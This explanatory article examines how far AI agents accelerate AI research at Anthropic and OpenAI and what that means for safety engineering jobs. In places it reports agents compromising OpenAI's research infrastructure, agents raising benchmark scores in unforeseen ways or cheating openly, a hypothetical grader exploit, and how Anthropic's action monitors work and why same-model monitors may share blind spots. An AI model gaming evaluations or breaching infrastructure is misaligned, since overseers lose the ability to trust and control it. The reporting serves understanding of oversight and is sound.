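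Such claims have been overstated before. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Some months later, the press reported him saying that AI was already writing that much of the code at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that it was not. The newer figure is easier to trust because Anthropic explains that it counts lines added to production code that it can trace to Claude.

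In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale devised by the research institute Epoch AI, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and did none of it fully autonomously.

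Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) ("Anthropic: Claude already leads 26% of internal AI R&D work"). Claude then studied how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated they were. The 26 per cent is a rough figure because Claude was rating its own contribution.

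OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is more modest about what agents can do alone. It announced an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August the research organisation's agents worked 3.1 days for every day of human work. But on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes over six months needed at least one human intervention. Researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning. Each researcher ran more experiments than ever before, but OpenAI also had many more chips, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone.

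### An outside estimate

Both companies sell the agents they describe. METR, the nonprofit behind RE-Bench, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. It estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

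The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of it.

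Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure in informal Slack polls, where users of the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into answering them, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI"). In May, METR (2026) had made a similar criticism of a staff survey in an Anthropic risk report, citing its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

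But even if every answer were accurate, a company whose staff write code 12 times faster would not improve its models 12 times faster, because people still have to decide what to build, wait for chips and check the results.

### Speeding up part of a job

The arithmetic is known in computing as Amdahl's law. If agents make a share p of a job s times faster and leave the rest unchanged, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

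1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose that 70 per cent of an engineer's job is implementation, meaning writing, running and debugging code, and that agents make this part ten times faster. Implementation then takes 7 per cent of the old total and the other work still takes 30 per cent, so the job takes 37 per cent of its former time and the engineer works 2.7 times faster. If only 20 per cent of a scientist's job is implementation, the same agents make her only 1.2 times faster.

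| Share of the job that is implementation | Speed-up if agents make it ten times faster | Speed-up if it takes no time at all | People needed to do the former work of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.25 | 8.2 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10.0 | 1.9 |

The last column assumes agents are ten times faster at implementation. The third column gives the most any coding agent could achieve without also taking over the other parts of the job.

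Deciding what to build and checking whether it works used to take 30 per cent of an engineer's time and now takes 81 per cent (30/37). This makes her work more like a scientist's, which supports the view that the two jobs are merging.

The example leaves out the time it takes to check the agents' work. If that adds a tenth of the original working time, the engineer is 2.1 times faster instead of 2.7. Anthropic found that human review became a bottleneck once its staff were producing much more code.

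### Whether employers need fewer engineers

The invented team's five scientists designed twenty experiments a month, and it needed four engineers to run them, each running up to six. If agents make the engineers 2.7 times faster and the scientists 1.2 times faster, the scientists design about 24 experiments a month and each engineer can run about 16, so two engineers are enough. The second engineer is worth more than before, adding about eight experiments a month instead of six, but a third would add nothing.

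The team needed one engineer for every 1.5 scientists before agents, and now needs one for every 3.3. If the same shift happened across the field, the number of engineering jobs would stay the same only if the number of scientists more than doubled, or if each scientist found many more experiments worth running.

Employers may well want more experiments if coding agents make them easier to run. Benjamin Todd said in May 2026 that METR had around 30 potentially valuable projects and enough staff for only one or two a quarter. At that rate, the projects would last about four to seven and a half years. METR could work 2.7 times faster and still have plenty to do. Anthropic says its staff now produce far more ideas, tools and initiatives than it can pursue.

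Other limits could keep an employer from hiring more engineers. A university group with four chips that are already busy gains little from faster coding, because its experiments still wait for the hardware. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks ease. A software company that builds products faster can sell more of them and hire with the proceeds, but a nonprofit safety organisation has to persuade a donor. Demand for engineers is therefore more likely to hold up at companies with chips and a long list of projects than in academic groups.

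Agents also create engineering work. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. A monitoring system checked every action before an agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000 in a month. A second system reviewed finished work, flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks and sent about 50 of those to people.

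Someone has to build the systems that monitor agents, decide what they should flag and update them as the agents change. After OpenAI discovered in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service that ran its training environments and brought it back with much tighter restrictions. Research teams had to reorganise their work around those restrictions. Agents can write some of the code for this too, but if a company uses the same model to do the work and to build the monitor, both may share a blind spot.

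### What agents can do in safety research

Agents did very well on safety problems in two experiments by Anthropic and its research fellows. In April 2026 the company published a test of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. Agents running on Claude closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the agents designed every experiment. The result didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells.

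In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* tested AI agents on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. The agents proposed training methods and data, tested them and revised them. They had to improve a model's scores on several safety benchmarks at once without making it much worse at other things. The study also tested ideas from experienced human researchers. On deception, the agents' best method closed 85 per cent of the gap between the starting model's score and a perfect score, compared with 20 per cent for the human ideas. A model that started at 60 out of 100 would finish at 94 with the agents' method and 68 with the human ideas.

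Anthropic reports that the agents found a working fix for all ten failures. The best methods also improved scores on benchmarks the agents had not seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These checks matter because an agent that tries enough methods will eventually find one that suits a particular test by luck. The agents tested repeatedly, so some of their lead may come from the number of attempts rather than better ideas, but that may make little difference to an employer deciding whether to hire another person to run such experiments.

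In both experiments, a benchmark could score every attempt the agents made. Many questions in safety research have no such benchmark, so an expert has to judge the answer.

Anthropic concluded from the April experiment that the bottleneck in alignment research was moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations, or finding measures that agents can improve on without gaming them. Even in that experiment, the agents sometimes raised their scores in ways the researchers had not foreseen.

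The imaginary project on planted faults has the same weakness. An agent could write the training script and the grader in an afternoon. But if the grader again counted crashes as sabotage, an agent told to remove the sabotage could score highly by teaching the model to write programs that never crash, without removing the deliberate faults.

Catching such errors gets harder as the output grows. Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, described three of its automated research runs that each produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon. Researchers who read them often misunderstood what had happened. The models sometimes cheated openly when told to raise a score, and the staff could not predict when.

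*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that errors of this kind could lead a company to trust an unsafe system. Training selects for output that reviewers accept, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are worst at spotting. Agents also make mistakes unlike human ones, and may offer arguments that people can't evaluate. Agents that share the same parameters and training also tend to make the same mistakes. If three independent reviewers each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a flaw, all three will miss it once in a thousand cases, but three copies of one model might all miss it nearly one time in ten.

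These arguments are about what could go wrong and don't show how often it does. They still suggest that a safety team should keep people who can find subtle errors in experiments, even after it no longer needs people to write the code.

### How the advice has changed

Some employers who spoke to MATS in late 2025 said that the way they work had "completely changed" in three years, and that they were moving towards agents that implement whole features alone. They found that senior engineers used these tools far better than juniors. An experienced engineer notices when generated code is badly designed and tells the agent how to fix it, whereas juniors often accept code that someone has to rewrite later. MATS concluded that automation may raise the standard people have to meet.

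The hypothetical research lead has 20 hours a week for supervision, enough to supervise five beginners or ten experienced iterators, who each complete one experiment a week. If she can also get an experiment done by spending two hours instructing agents and checking their work, she can complete ten a week without hiring anyone, compared with five from the beginners. But if the iterators also use agents and work 2.7 times faster, ten of them complete 27 a week. In this example, agents reduce the lead's need for beginners and make experienced iterators more valuable.

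Beginners may also lose chances to learn. One Anthropic employee regretted that people no longer asked each other for small favours, such as help getting a script to run, because Claude was faster. At OpenAI, attendance fell at the office hours where teams helped researchers fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Such requests take up senior people's time, but they also let new engineers get to know colleagues and see how an expert debugs.

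The MATS interviews are already somewhat dated, because they took place before Claude's share of "led" work at Anthropic rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent. Anthropic says that many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. If so, senior engineers' advantage in recognising bad code may already be shrinking. John Teichman, who ran the interviews, later said that the leading companies admit AI will largely replace iterators' skills within a few years.

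Benjamin Todd was more optimistic in May 2026, arguing that engineers who review AI-generated code are busier and more valuable than ever, because agents are useful only if somebody can check their output. More generally, he thinks that automating part of a job often raises both pay and employment. His examples were radiologists, whose numbers have grown although AI reads images well, and bank tellers. Cash machines halved the staff a branch needed, which made branches cheaper to open. Banks opened so many that the number of tellers rose for 20 years, then fell when customers began banking on their phones.

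Neither the radiologist comparison nor the bank comparison fits safety engineers well. Todd says radiologists spend about a third of their time on images, much less than the 70 per cent in the engineering example. Banks earned money from each new branch. Todd gave no figures on the pay or hiring of engineers who review code, so he supports his claim about them mainly with the general argument.

Code review is being automated too. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer reads every proposed change before anyone can add it to the codebase. The company estimated that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai service. People would have had to find the rest, but the tool is still new.

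Skill with coding agents is unlikely to stay rare. The share of GitHub projects that show signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, according to Anthropic, and users of Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. A newcomer who offers an employer only that skill will face a lot of competition. The MATS findings favour people who have built and maintained large programs and can judge an agent's work, the same experience production teams already wanted.

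### Whether judgement will be automated too

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that AI may eventually acquire research taste, as it acquired the ability to explain jokes. Advice to develop taste assumes instead that agents will take over implementation and leave judgement to people. Anthropic adds that big new ideas in AI arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents already do well.

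The company tested this on its own researchers' work with Claude between January and March 2026. It picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. The model's step was judged better in 51 per cent of cases for the best model of November 2025, and in 64 per cent for the best of April 2026.

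However, Anthropic chose moments at which people had done badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. At those rates, a model would beat the researchers overall only if more than two-thirds of their decisions were poor. The trend is steep, but the test covers the next step in an investigation that a person had already chosen, so it shows little about whether a model can choose the investigation.

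Outside observers also disagree about how close full automation is. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation from METR's report puts AI that can build its own successor less than a year away. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but said it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and was not confident. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted many of METR's conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also noted METR's finding that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

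If agents acquire judgement soon after mastering implementation, the PhD student loses at least as much as the engineer, because she spends five years developing the judgement that was supposed to stay valuable. If they don't, the engineer's advantage fades first. Todd expects most jobs to go through a period of rising productivity and pay, then decline once AI can do all the work. He advises people to start with what is valuable now and move when that changes. This advice suits an experienced software engineer, who can join a safety team within months and benefit while pay is still rising. A beginner who needs several years of ordinary programming jobs before a safety team will hire him has to guess whether that period will last until he is ready.
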